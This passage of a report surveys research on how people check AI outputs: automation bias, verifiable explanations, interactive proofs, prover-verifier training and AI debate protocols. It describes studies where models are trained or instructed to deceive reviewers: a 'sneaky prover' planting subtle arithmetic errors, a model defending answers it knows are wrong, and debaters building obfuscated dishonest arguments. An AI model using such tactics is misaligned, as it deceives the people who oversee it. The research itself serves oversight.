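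Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the comparison for generative AI, using 420 mostly newer papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the smaller set of experiments that also measured AI alone, people with AI did worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). If scores follow a bell curve, the average score for people with AI was at about the 36th percentile of the better performer's scores.

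AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the numbers for this analysis. Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each stage themselves and had an agent from another model family check more. They acknowledge that the two families may make similar mistakes. Results varied widely between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any particular job.

In almost all the decision tasks in the 2024 analysis, the AI gave a complete answer and a person made the final choice. Both analyses suggest that dividing the work may be better, although the 2024 analysis had only three experiments on this and its result could be due to chance. In the 2026 analysis, people and AI did better together when they handled different parts of the task, but Vaccaro and colleagues warn that this link may not be causal.

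*Designing human and generative AI collaboration* (Hosanagar and Ahn, 2026) compared three ways of dividing a 1,000-word creative writing task between people and AI. When the AI planned, drafted and edited while people mainly approved or rejected its work, quality and satisfaction were lower than in the other two arrangements, and the work took no less time.

These results suggest that the user's review, rather than the model, can add nothing, a possibility the original dilemma leaves out. This happens when a user who has no way to test an answer overrules a better model. But most of these experiments measured second opinions, not comparisons of an output with its source.

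### Explanations that people can check

Many developers have hoped that explanations would help people decide when to trust an AI. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they help people verify the answer. In their example, an AI says that there is a way through a maze and highlights a path. Without the path, a person would have to solve the maze to check the answer, but with it they only have to follow the line and make sure that it crosses no walls.

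The path is just as easy to check whether the AI searched the maze, copied the answer or guessed. Fok and Weld therefore consider it largely irrelevant to these decisions whether an explanation describes the AI's actual reasoning. That could still matter to an engineer who wants to know whether the system will work on other mazes. The path is a certificate in the sense used for NP problems, so a path that runs into a wall doesn't show that the maze has no solution.

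Fok and Weld list 29 combinations of study and task. In 24 of them, the explanation didn't let people verify the AI's answer, usually because it only showed which factors had influenced the AI most. In 21 of those 24, people using the AI with explanations failed to beat whichever did better alone, people or the AI. In the other three they succeeded, but they also succeeded without the explanations. In all five combinations where the explanation let people verify the answer, people using the AI with explanations beat both people alone and the AI alone. This strongly supports the thesis, though Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations let people verify the answer.

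Later evidence mostly supports the thesis. *From model failure to system harm* describes a study of 457 clinicians in which a biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 points and image-based explanations gave no significant protection. The 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues is some evidence against it, because AI improved people's performance more when it explained itself. But that could happen simply because explanations persuade people to follow a model that performs better than they do.

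### Explanations that make people faster and more credulous

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had 80 online workers judge claims written to fool readers. Half the claims were false. With no help, people were right 59% of the time. Those who read ten passages from Wikipedia were right 73% of the time, and those who read ChatGPT's verdict and explanation were right 74% of the time. People spent about one minute per claim with the explanation and two and a half minutes with the passages.

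Whether ChatGPT's explanations helped more than the passages depended on whether its verdict was right. When it was right, people who read its explanations judged correctly 87% of the time, compared with 79% for people who had the passages. When it was wrong, the figures were 35% and 54%. At these rates, explanations lead to more correct judgements than passages only if the model is right more than about 70% of the time. ChatGPT was right 78% of the time, so a reader who copied its verdicts would have done slightly better than the people who read its explanations and judged for themselves.

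*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people check details that an AI has taken from articles. About 30% of the details were wrong. People who saw the three most relevant paragraphs judged about as accurately as those who had the whole article, and took less time. People who saw an AI explanation were also quick, but missed more errors. This was a harsh test because the researchers had told the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, but users do something similar when they ask a chatbot to explain why its answer is right.

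### How much of a model's reasoning users see

Many recent models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* cites evidence that this reasoning can omit factors that biased the answer, so it may not be a complete record of how the model reached it. Users of the leading models usually don't see the full reasoning either. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear to show summaries of it.

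Palod and colleagues tested whether supporting text helps people who can't check an AI's answer themselves. They gave high-school graduates eight difficult science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, along with answers from the model DeepSeek R1, half of which were wrong. Each of five groups of 25 people saw different supporting text.

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
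|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

Showing people arguments only for an answer made them accept more right answers and more wrong ones. Showing them arguments for and against it made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Palod and colleagues conclude that only this second format helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, but people who saw the full reasoning made just as many correct judgements. With about 200 judgements per group, each percentage in the last column could be off by about seven points, so the ranking is uncertain. In every group, people accepted nearly half of the wrong answers or more.

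### What helps reviewers, and what it costs

People rely less on wrong advice if they must commit to an answer before they see the AI's. The experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* had made initial estimates, which may be one reason they seldom switched. But answering first means doing the task by hand, so the model saves no work. An investor could reduce this work by writing down only a rough range for each company's debt before opening the brief. The range would reveal an error of a factor of ten, but not a figure that was 5% too low because it came from the previous year.

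Showing people only the relevant passages saves time but can leave out evidence elsewhere in the document. In Si and colleagues' study, the ten passages shown contained all the evidence needed for only 81.5% of the claims. Irons and colleagues suggest giving people the full source for complex answers.

**Planted errors.** A manager can put known errors into some outputs and tell reviewers afterwards which ones they missed. The closest evidence that this would help is Shaw and Nave's third experiment, in which they paid some participants for right answers and told them after each problem whether they were correct. Those participants rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, while the others rejected 20%. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the money from the effect of the feedback.

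Planted errors also measure how good a reviewer is. If a reviewer finds 12 of 20 planted errors and 30 real ones, their estimated catch rate is 60%, which suggests that there were 50 real errors and the reviewer missed 20. This assumes that the planted errors were as hard to find as the real ones. The estimate is also rough, because finding 12 of 20 is compatible with a catch rate anywhere from 36% to 81%, which would mean between about 7 and 53 missed errors. At 18 minutes per brief, reviewing 20 briefs with planted errors takes six hours, and someone has to remove every planted error before the briefs go out.

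Checking one figure at a time is easier than judging a whole page. However, *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out that each extra check is another chance to reject a true claim. If a reviewer wrongly rejects 2% of correct figures, about one in six fully correct briefs with nine figures will have at least one figure rejected. Checking small steps can also keep reviewers from seeing the argument as a whole. In an earlier experiment by Saunders and colleagues, people who each saw a single step of an argument caught some bad arguments, but their combined verdicts were unreliable.

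Splitting the work doesn't prevent fatigue either. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) limited its sessions to ten questions, or 20 to 30 minutes, because earlier research had found that attention and accuracy decline during long checking sessions. A lawyer's eight hours of confirming citations far exceed that limit, though the investor's 18 minutes fall within it.

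*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians received advice from ChatGPT that contained deliberate errors in three of six cases. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's score on a standard test and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light based on three models from other families. This half scored 7.6 points higher than the other, with an interval from 1.4 to 13.9. The rating requires running three more models for every answer, and the light may be green when all three make the same mistake as ChatGPT.

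### Where future reviewers come from

Experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than inexperienced ones, so good review depends on a supply of experienced people. That supply could shrink, because experts may lose skills they stop using and beginners may never acquire them.

The evidence for both is limited. Shaw and Nave cite research by Budzyń and colleagues in which doctors who regularly relied on AI during endoscopy appeared to become worse at working without it. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) warns that workers who routinely defer to AI may gradually lose the ability to reason independently. Shaw and Nave's own experiments can't show this, because they measured answers to seven problems, not changes in skill over months. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* bases its warnings about trainees' over-reliance largely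 on opinion pieces and surveys. It also cites experiments in which structured help from a model improved diagnoses in the short term.

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) use an economic model that assumes the cost of automating a task keeps falling as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. In the model, the cost of verifying the result falls much less because it depends on human time and experience. AI systems can then do more and more work that people can't afford to check, and human capacity to verify becomes the main limit on how much useful work gets done.

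In Catalini and colleagues' model, automation also reduces people's capacity to check AI output. People become experts partly by doing routine work, so a firm that automates its junior jobs stops training its future reviewers, a problem they call the "Missing Junior Loop". Existing experts also help to replace themselves by turning what they know into training data. Firms may still find it profitable to use unchecked work if other people bear much of the harm. Similarly, workers in Huang and colleagues' model delegate blindly at their employer's expense.

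A shortage of senior analysts could appear slowly. Suppose a bank has 30 senior credit analysts who each serve for 30 years. One retires each year, and a junior who has finished ten years of training takes their place. If the bank halves its junior hiring, it will still have 30 senior analysts ten years later. It will have 25 after 20 years and 15 after 40. Once the bank notices the shortage, it will need another ten years to train replacements.

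Whether 15 analysts would be too few depends on how much there is to check and how long each check takes. If checks took half as long, 15 analysts could do the work of 30. Lean's kernel, page citations and sampling all reduce the time people spend checking, so biology alone doesn't determine how long verification takes. Catalini and colleagues accept that better tools can help, and they propose AI-driven practice to train people faster. They doubt that AI can simply check AI, because models share blind spots.

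Their conclusions follow from assumptions about how fast the two costs fall, not measurements. The experiments on automation bias show that many people already miss errors they could have caught, but they don't show that the number of competent reviewers is shrinking. Testing that would require following juniors who use AI over several years to see whether they catch fewer errors without it than juniors who learned by hand.

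## Checking an argument one could not have produced

Most participants in the experiments on automation bias judged an answer by reading it, and many accepted wrong ones. A reviewer can do better by asking questions that would probably expose a wrong answer. Such questions can let a weak checker test claims it could not have worked out itself.

### Interactive proofs

Suppose a colour-blind man has two balls that look identical to him, and a friend tells him they are different colours. He puts them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. If the colours differ, the friend is right every time, but if they are the same, the friend can only guess and has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting ten answers in a row right. After ten right answers, the man has good reason to believe his friend, though he still can't see the difference.

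This is an interactive proof, an idea that Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in 1985. A powerful but untrusted prover makes a claim, and a weaker verifier asks questions, usually chosen at random, before accepting or rejecting it. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) sets out the two guarantees. Completeness means that an honest prover can always convince the verifier of a true claim. Soundness means that no prover, however powerful, can convince the verifier of a false claim with probability above a fixed limit, which is 1/1,024 for ten rounds with the balls. Soundness depends on the prover not knowing the verifier's random choices in advance, because a friend who saw the coin could answer correctly whatever the colours were.

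Amit and colleagues add that the verifier must use less computation than the honest prover, because otherwise it could do the prover's work itself. Premise 3 of the dilemma is in effect the claim that this condition usually fails.

The theorem IP = PSPACE, which Adi Shamir proved in 1992 according to *State of the Art Report* (2023), shows how much a weak verifier can check. IP is the class of problems that have an interactive proof with a polynomial-time verifier. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One such problem is whether the first player can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex, on a board of any size. A written strategy would need a reply to every sequence of moves, which is too much to read when the board is large. By Shamir's theorem, a powerful enough prover could still answer a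 manageable number of questions and convince an ordinary computer that the first player can force a win.

The theorem allows the prover unlimited computing power, which no real model has. Later researchers developed "doubly efficient" proofs, in which the honest prover also works in polynomial time. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) applies them to overseeing AI systems. A program acts as the verifier and needs only a few human judgements to catch a wrong claim. But those judgements count as correct by definition, so the guarantees don't cover cases where the person makes a mistake.

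### One hidden conflict and one wrong product

Suppose a model drafts a conference schedule that has to meet 20 requirements, but it breaks one by booking Lee for a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and a panel from 10:15 to 10:45. An organiser who checks one requirement at random has a 1/20 chance of finding the conflict. If the organiser keeps picking at random, with repeats allowed, the chance of missing it after n checks is (19/20)^n, which takes 59 checks to fall below 5%. Checking all 20 requirements once takes about a third of that work and is certain to find the conflict.

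Random checks work much better on the multiplication of matrices, which are grids of numbers. Each entry in the product of A and B combines a row of A with a column of B, so multiplying two large matrices takes a lot of arithmetic. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds published a quick test of whether a claimed product C is right:

1. Toss a coin for each column to decide whether to include it.
2. Add up the chosen columns of C.
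3. Add up the same columns of B, and multiply A by the single column that results.
4. Accept if the answers from steps 2 and 3 match.

For example, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose a model gives 51 instead of 50. If the coins choose only the second column, step 2 gives 22 and 51, while step 3 gives 1×6 + 2×8 = 22 and 3×6 + 4×8 = 50, and the mismatch between 51 and 50 exposes the error. Choosing both columns also exposes it, but choosing only the first column or neither does not.

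A correct product always passes the test, and a wrong one fails at least half the time. If a column contains a wrong entry and the coin tosses for all the other columns are fixed, including that column changes the difference between the two answers, so the difference can't be zero both with the column and without it. The probability that a wrong product passes five tests is therefore at most 1/32, or about 3%.

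| | Schedule with one conflict | Wrong matrix product |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that one random check finds the error | 1/20 | at least 1/2 |
| Chance that five checks all miss it | 77% | at most 3% |
| Random checks needed for 95% confidence | 59 | 5 |
| Work in a complete check | 20 comparisons | the whole multiplication |

For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, five tests take about 30 million additions and multiplications, while multiplying by the usual method takes about 2 billion. The difference is much smaller for small matrices. With 20 rows and columns, the tests take 11,700 operations and multiplying takes 15,600.

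If only one of the million entries is wrong, recalculating one at random will almost never find it. Freivalds' test finds it half the time because the wrong entry affects half of the possible sums. Spot checks work when the support for a claim is arranged so that any error shows up in many places, but the conflict in Lee's schedule shows up in only one.

By the PCP theorem, proved in the early 1990s, a computer can rewrite any formal proof so that a checker needs to read only a fixed number of randomly chosen bits, however long the proof is. Any attempt to prove a false statement in this form will fail the check at least half the time. A related method uses encryption to keep the checker from learning the argument. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) describes how someone with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis could convince experts that they had one by answering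 random challenges. The experts would learn nothing about the proof except a limit on its length.

If one step of a 50-step argument in ordinary prose is wrong, a reader who checks ten steps at random will miss the error 80% of the time.

### When the reviewer makes mistakes

The classical theory assumes that the verifier carries out every check correctly. Baotong Zhang, Dean Foster and João Sedoc allow for human mistakes in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, published in September 2026. Their reviewer keeps a running score of the evidence for a claim, which starts at 1 and rises with each passed check. The reviewer accepts the claim if the score reaches a threshold fixed in advance, and rejects it if any check fails or the rounds run out.

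A passed check is stronger evidence when a false claim would have been less likely to pass it. Suppose a reviewer carries out Freivalds' test correctly 90% of the time, and a botched test might pass anything. A wrong product then passes with probability at most 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, so each pass multiplies the score by 1/0.55, or about 1.8. To keep the chance of accepting a wrong product to 5%, the reviewer sets the threshold at 1/0.05, or 20. Five passes bring the score to only 19.9, so this reviewer needs six, while a reviewer who made no mistakes would need five.

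The first theorem shows that the chance of the reviewer ever accepting a false claim is at most the chosen limit, whatever the model answers, even if it adapts its answers to earlier questions. This is because a false claim's score can't rise on average. In the example, each check multiplies the score by 1/0.55 with a probability of at most 0.55, and otherwise reduces it to zero. Since the score starts at 1 and doesn't rise on average, it has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20.

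The second theorem covers true claims. In each round, the model has to give an adequate answer and the reviewer has to check it correctly. The chance that the reviewer accepts a true claim is at least the product of those probabilities over all the rounds, provided that the threshold can be reached. If the model always answers adequately, the reviewer who is right 90% of the time has a guaranteed chance of only 0.9^6, or 53%, of accepting a correct product over six rounds. Extra checks therefore protect against false claims but lower the guaranteed chance of accepting true ones.

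Zhang and colleagues compare two ways for a reviewer to check the product of two 20 × 20 matrices, running five Freivalds tests or multiplying the matrices directly. They want the reviewer to accept at most 5% of wrong products and reject at most 10% of correct ones, and they assume that smaller tasks are easier to do correctly. On their numbers, a reviewer who runs five tests accepts at most 3.3% of wrong products and at least 91.1% of correct ones. A reviewer who multiplies directly could accept 6.2% of wrong products, because they might make a mistake in the longer calculation. With four tests, the reviewer could accept too many wrong products, and with six, the guaranteed acceptance rate for correct products would fall below 90%.

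This advantage depends on the figures assumed for mental effort. If direct multiplication were half as demanding as assumed, it would meet both targets too. Nobody has measured these quantities in people.

A reviewer will often want to follow up something suspicious instead of checking at random. The first theorem still applies if each question has a fixed chance of being a random check and the model can't distinguish random checks from the others. But reaching the threshold can take far more checks than going through every requirement once. For a schedule with 100 requirements and a reviewer who is right 90% of the time, it takes 332 passed checks if every check is random, and 1,663 if only a fifth are.

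The guarantee also covers only one review of one fixed claim. If the model revises its answer after each rejection, the reviewer has to start again, and the overall chance of accepting a wrong answer can grow with each attempt. That chance also grows when a user keeps generating answers until one passes.

### Simulations with a model as the reviewer

Zhang and colleagues also report simulations in which one model defended an answer and a second could accept it, reject it or challenge its weakest part. They compared the answers the second model accepted unrevised with all the others.

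Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 198 hard science questions from the GPQA Diamond test, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 reviewed its answers. Answers accepted without revision were right 93.5% of the time, compared with 51.1% for the others. The gap was similar when GPT-5.4 answered and a smaller model reviewed (97.6% versus 62.8%). For a pair of Gemini models, the gap was only 6.6 points, which could be due to chance.

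The results were worse on 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test. Haiku accepted 25% of Sonnet's right answers without revision and 32% of its wrong ones, so its acceptance was no evidence that an answer was right. The likelihood ratio was about 0.8, compared with 4.5 on GPQA Diamond. Haiku may have lacked the knowledge to challenge the difficult parts. Acceptance was still informative when Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed GPT-5.5's answers, because Gemini accepted 73% of the right ones and 37% of the wrong ones.

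In another test on GPQA Diamond, Sonnet had to defend an answer it knew to be wrong. Haiku accepted 6% of these answers, and 9% when Sonnet also knew that its reviewer was a smaller model and it had instructions to keep up a convincing defence. The test covers only two ways of deceiving a reviewer, while the first theorem covers all of them.

The simulations don't test either theorem. The reviewing model ran no checks with a known chance of catching an error, and it kept no score. No people took part, so the results can't show how often a person would carry out such checks correctly.

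### Training models to write checkable solutions

A reviewer's task is easier if the model supports its answer in a form that is easy to check. Training a model only to be right can make its solutions harder to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics problems and rewarded it only for correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible. The researchers gave people 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. According to OpenAI, where the researchers worked, people made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on solutions from less heavily trained models.

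Kirchner and colleagues then trained the large model, the prover, against a verifier built with about a thousandth of the computing power. In its "helpful" role, the prover earned rewards for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in its "sneaky" role, for wrong solutions that convinced it. After each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on both kinds of solutions, which made it harder to fool.

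Over several rounds, the helpful prover solved more problems, and people judged its solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, its solutions were correct more often than the original model's and just as easy to judge. But it solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correctness, a loss the researchers call a "legibility tax".

The sneaky prover's mistakes became harder to spot. In one late example, the task is to paint 1,150 square feet, and a gallon covers 400. The solution divides 1,150 by 400, gets 3.25 instead of 2.875, and rounds up to four gallons instead of three. Every other step follows correctly. In a small pilot study, people also became worse at judging the sneaky solutions over the rounds, though Kirchner and colleagues warn that the study's design was flawed.

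Training became unstable when the verifier was ten times smaller than the prover. When the two were the same size, the verifier did not become harder to fool, possibly because the sneaky prover could predict its mistakes. The method needs problems with known answers, and the researchers tried it only on school mathematics. They hope models trained this way will also write clearly about questions without known answers, but they did not test this.

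*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tests whether dividing the work between two models can avoid the loss of accuracy. One model solves the problem, and the other, the "translator", learns to rewrite the solution in a form that is easier to check. This made solutions clearer without reducing accuracy, but the researchers have not yet measured whether people check them better.

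### Models that prove each answer

A learned verifier can have weaknesses that nobody has found. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) uses learned verifiers and contrasts them with the hand-written ones used by Amit and colleagues, who train "self-proving" models to produce proofs that a fixed program accepts. People can prove that such a program is sound before using it.

Their test case was the greatest common divisor, the largest whole number that divides two others exactly. For 84 and 30 it is 6. Dividing both numbers by 6 shows only that it is a common divisor. To prove that it is the greatest, the model supplies two more numbers, here −1 and 3, and the program confirms that −1 × 84 + 3 × 30 = 6. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide this sum, so none can be larger than 6, and a wrong answer cannot pass the check.

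| Training method | Correct answers | Answers proved |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | none |
| Answers with proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then rewards for accepted proofs | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Answers with proofs and intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The second model in the table was nearly always right but could prove only about three-fifths of its answers. A user who accepted only proved answers would have rejected many correct ones, but would know that each accepted answer was right without relying on the model's track record. Including intermediate steps in training enabled the model to prove most of the answers that would have been rejected.

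This guarantee holds for every accepted answer, but only on tasks for which someone has written a sound checking program. With the methods used here, each task also needs its own trained model. Kirchner's method could work on more tasks because the verifier is trained on examples, but it can't rule out a wrong solution that both the verifier and the reader accept.

### Claims that lack this structure

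Many of an analyst's conclusions cannot be checked against a complete list of requirements or by a test with a known chance of exposing an error. "The merger caused the fall in sales" depends on what would have happened without the merger, which no document records. A forecast depends on events that have not happened yet. Zhang and colleagues also exclude contested judgements, because their theorems apply only to claims that are definitely true or false.

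Part of the investor's closing judgement can have the right structure. The narrower claim that a company's current cash covers every debt payment due in the next year can be checked against a complete list of those payments, taken from the notes to the filing. The investor should make that list without the model's help, as the organiser in Zhang and colleagues' example lists the requirements before questioning the model. Otherwise the model could leave out a payment and every check would still pass.

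The narrower claim isn't enough to show which company is soundest, because that also depends on next year's sales, whether banks will renew the companies' loans, and how much weight to give each risk. The investor can question the model about all of these and may come to understand the companies better. But nobody knows how often a wrong judgement would go undetected under such questioning, so under Zhang and colleagues' rule good answers would add nothing to the score.

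## Debate and AI critique as help for a weaker judge

An investor who asks one model which company is soundest can test its answers only against their own limited knowledge. A second AI could point out something the investor doesn't know, such as that a company's debt falls due next month. The investor doesn't have to trust the second AI, because they can check the due date in the filing.

Researchers on scalable oversight have built several methods on this idea. Each uses AI to replace a judgement that is too hard for a person with one they can make. Where this works, it answers the first horn of the dilemma, because with help the user can verify an output they couldn't have verified alone.

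### Critique and decomposition

In critique, one model gives an answer, another looks for flaws in it, and a person checks the reported flaws. This can help with claims of absence, such as the claim that the lawyer's twelve documents are the only relevant ones out of 40,000. The critic can disprove this by naming a thirteenth, and the lawyer then only has to read that one.

If the critic finds nothing, the strength of that evidence depends on how often it catches missing documents. Suppose it finds a missing document 80% of the time when there is one and never raises a false alarm. It then stays silent on 20% of incomplete lists and on all complete ones, so its silence is five times as likely if the list is complete as if it isn't. The lawyer can estimate the 80% by removing known relevant documents from some lists and counting how often the critic finds the gap.

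*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reviews earlier experiments in which model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code. The models sometimes invented problems. In the work on summaries (Saunders et al., 2022), larger models were better critics, but their own outputs were harder to criticise.

Another method is to break a hard question into smaller ones. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes "factored cognition", in which a person divides a task into subtasks that each take a manageable time. To decide which company is soundest, the investor might first ask whether each one can pay the debts due next year, and then how much cash it has and when each payment falls due. But if every question leads to five smaller ones, four rounds of splitting leave 625 to answer. Debate avoids most of them by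 following only the branch on which two models disagree.

### A debate over the closing judgement

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the basic rules. Two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which system gave more true and useful information, and one wins only if the other loses. Neither has to defend an answer it rates as wrong.

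Suppose one model names company A as the soundest because it has the least long-term debt, and its opponent names company B. The opponent points out that A also has $400 million of debt due within a year, listed separately in its accounts. A's $150 million in cash and the $100 million it expects from its operations won't cover that. The first model replies that A can borrow up to $500 million under an agreement with its banks. The opponent objects that A has already borrowed $450 million of that.

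The models now disagree about only one figure, the unused part of A's credit line. The investor checks the note on borrowings in A's filing, which lists the unused part as $50 million. A therefore has $300 million to meet a payment of $400 million, and the opponent wins unless the first model has another reply.

The investor could settle this without any training in credit analysis, but relied on the models for everything they didn't dispute. If both models had overlooked a large pension debt at B, the investor would not have heard about it from the debate. Shared oversights are more likely when the debaters are copies of the same model, since copies tend to make the same mistakes.

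### How one line of argument can stand for many

Irving and colleagues base their hopes for debate on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, both debaters do best by telling the truth, and a judge can learn a lot from the single line of argument they choose to dispute.

"AI safety via debate" shows how far debate could extend a judge's reach by replacing the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time and giving the debaters unlimited computing power. A judge who only checks a certificate can settle questions in NP. If both debaters play perfectly, the judge of a debate can settle any question in PSPACE, the same class that a single prover can reach by answering the judge's random questions.

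The researchers' example of counting prime numbers also works for newspaper articles. Suppose a model claims that exactly 3,000 of 10,000 articles say that immigration lowers wages, and its opponent disputes this. The first model must state how many such articles are in each half of the pile. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong too, and the opponent picks that half. The first model then splits that half and gives a count for each part. After 14 rounds, one article is left, and the judge reads it.

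This debate tests an exact count by having the judge read one article, while a random sample of 200 gave only a rough estimate of the share. But the opponent must know the right label for every article, and the result depends entirely on how the judge reads that one article. If it is ambiguous, the judge's decision may be no better than chance.

Irving and colleagues also ran a small test with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that saw only six pixels of each image. It identified 59.4% of the digits when the pixels were chosen at random. When an honest debater and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. The debaters could choose misleading pixels but couldn't change them. The liar also had to commit to one wrong digit in advance. Without that rule, the honest debater won only 74.4% of the time.

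### Arguments too large to search

The PSPACE result requires debaters that can always find the flaw in a false argument. In debates between people about physics problems, researchers found that the honest side often couldn't. Barnes and Christiano call this the problem of obfuscated arguments in *Debate update*. The dishonest debater presents an argument with so many steps that neither side knows which one is wrong, although both know that the conclusion is false.

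They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factored, although a standard test proves that it isn't prime. A dishonest debater argues that it is prime because it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false. But anyone who could reliably tell which one is false could factor the number.

In this example, the honest debater might still persuade the judge that the standard test is much easier to check than the dishonest argument. The physics arguments were harder to tell apart. To build a dishonest one, a debater picks a supporting claim that sounds relevant and would have about an even chance of being true even if the answer were wrong. After repeating this many times, the debater has either reached a true claim or collected enough false ones to support almost anything. The judge then sees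 a long argument that one debater thinks is probably sound and the other thinks has a mistake somewhere, and an honest argument on a hard question can look the same.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if a random search would find a flaw when the argument is wrong, either because the argument is short or because it would take many flaws to overturn it. This rules out much expert knowledge. A credit analyst who has seen hundreds of similar companies may be right to feel 90% confident in one, but be unable to write out a case that a layperson could check step by step.

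### Protocols that reject fragile arguments

One response is to require the debater who makes an argument to find the mistake in the other debater's doubts about it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the two debaters different jobs. The prover, Alice, breaks her claim into subclaims, and the estimator, Bob, gives each one a probability of being true. Alice must then pick a subclaim and argue that Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that point. If neither can find a mistake, Bob wins.

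In the RSA-2048 example, Bob could give each of Alice's two claims a probability of 50%. If X makes each claim equally likely to be the false one, Alice can't tell which of his estimates to attack, so her argument fails even though Bob never found its flaw.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice without much more computation than she uses. An honest Alice can win too, provided her argument is stable, which means that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims don't change whether the conclusion is true. If a true claim has no stable argument that Alice can find, the protocol rejects it. (The current version, dated July 2026, corrects an error in how the first one defined stability.)

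*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) offers a simpler protocol for the same kinds of claim. Bob can either win the debate by showing that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, or choose a subclaim to examine further.

Suppose Alice and Bob agree that a statistical assumption is justified if most published papers on it support it, and Alice claims that two-thirds do. If the assumption isn't justified, at most half of the papers support it, so she is wrong about at least a sixth of all papers. Bob picks one at random from the papers she counts as support and has at least a 1 in 4 chance (1/6 ÷ 2/3) of exposing a false claim. A judge who examined eleven papers picked this way would miss the problem at most about 4% of the time. But if Alice claims that 50 of 99 papers support the assumption, one mistake is enough to change the answer, and Bob would have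 to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. Under the protocol, he can reject her argument as too sensitive, even if she is right.

A short argument can pass this test even if every part of it is essential. The case against company A needs four figures: the payment due, the cash, the cash from operations and the unused credit. If any is wrong, checking one at random will find an error at least a quarter of the time. With 50 essential steps, the chance could be as low as 1 in 50.

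The saving is much larger when subclaims rest on further subclaims. If each claim rests on 99 others, there are 970,299 claims at the third level. With a 1 in 4 chance at each level, one run of the debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of exposing a lie, so 191 runs are enough for 95% confidence.

Under this protocol, an honest debater does best by staying honest whatever the other debater does, and the guarantee covers each individual claim rather than an average over many. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it uses human judgement only by asking for verdicts. But both protocols assume that the person judges the final subclaim correctly and that everyone agrees on how the subclaims support the conclusion. For an investor, both assumptions may fail when the dispute is about how much a possible fall in sales should count against a company.

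### Debates with human judges

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recount that in 2022 experiments, debates of one or two turns didn't help people answer questions about a text. In 2023 and 2024, longer debates did help when the debaters could quote a text that the judge couldn't see. In 2024, a group led by Zachary Kenton used AI models instead of people as judges. When those judges had the same information as the debaters, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judges answer alone.

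Many of these experiments compared debate with "consultancy", in which one adviser argues for an answer and the judge can ask it questions. In most of them, the adviser had to defend the wrong answer half the time. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, human judges in consultancies often chose the wrong answer because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence.

Carro and colleagues' own study, from October 2026, tested whether debate can correct beliefs that people already hold. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, on ten little-known scientific and technical subjects, and arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the subject. One pair was about whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only funded early research. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended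 one of the statements, in three turns of up to 100 words each. They collected 507 human judgements across five versions of the experiment.

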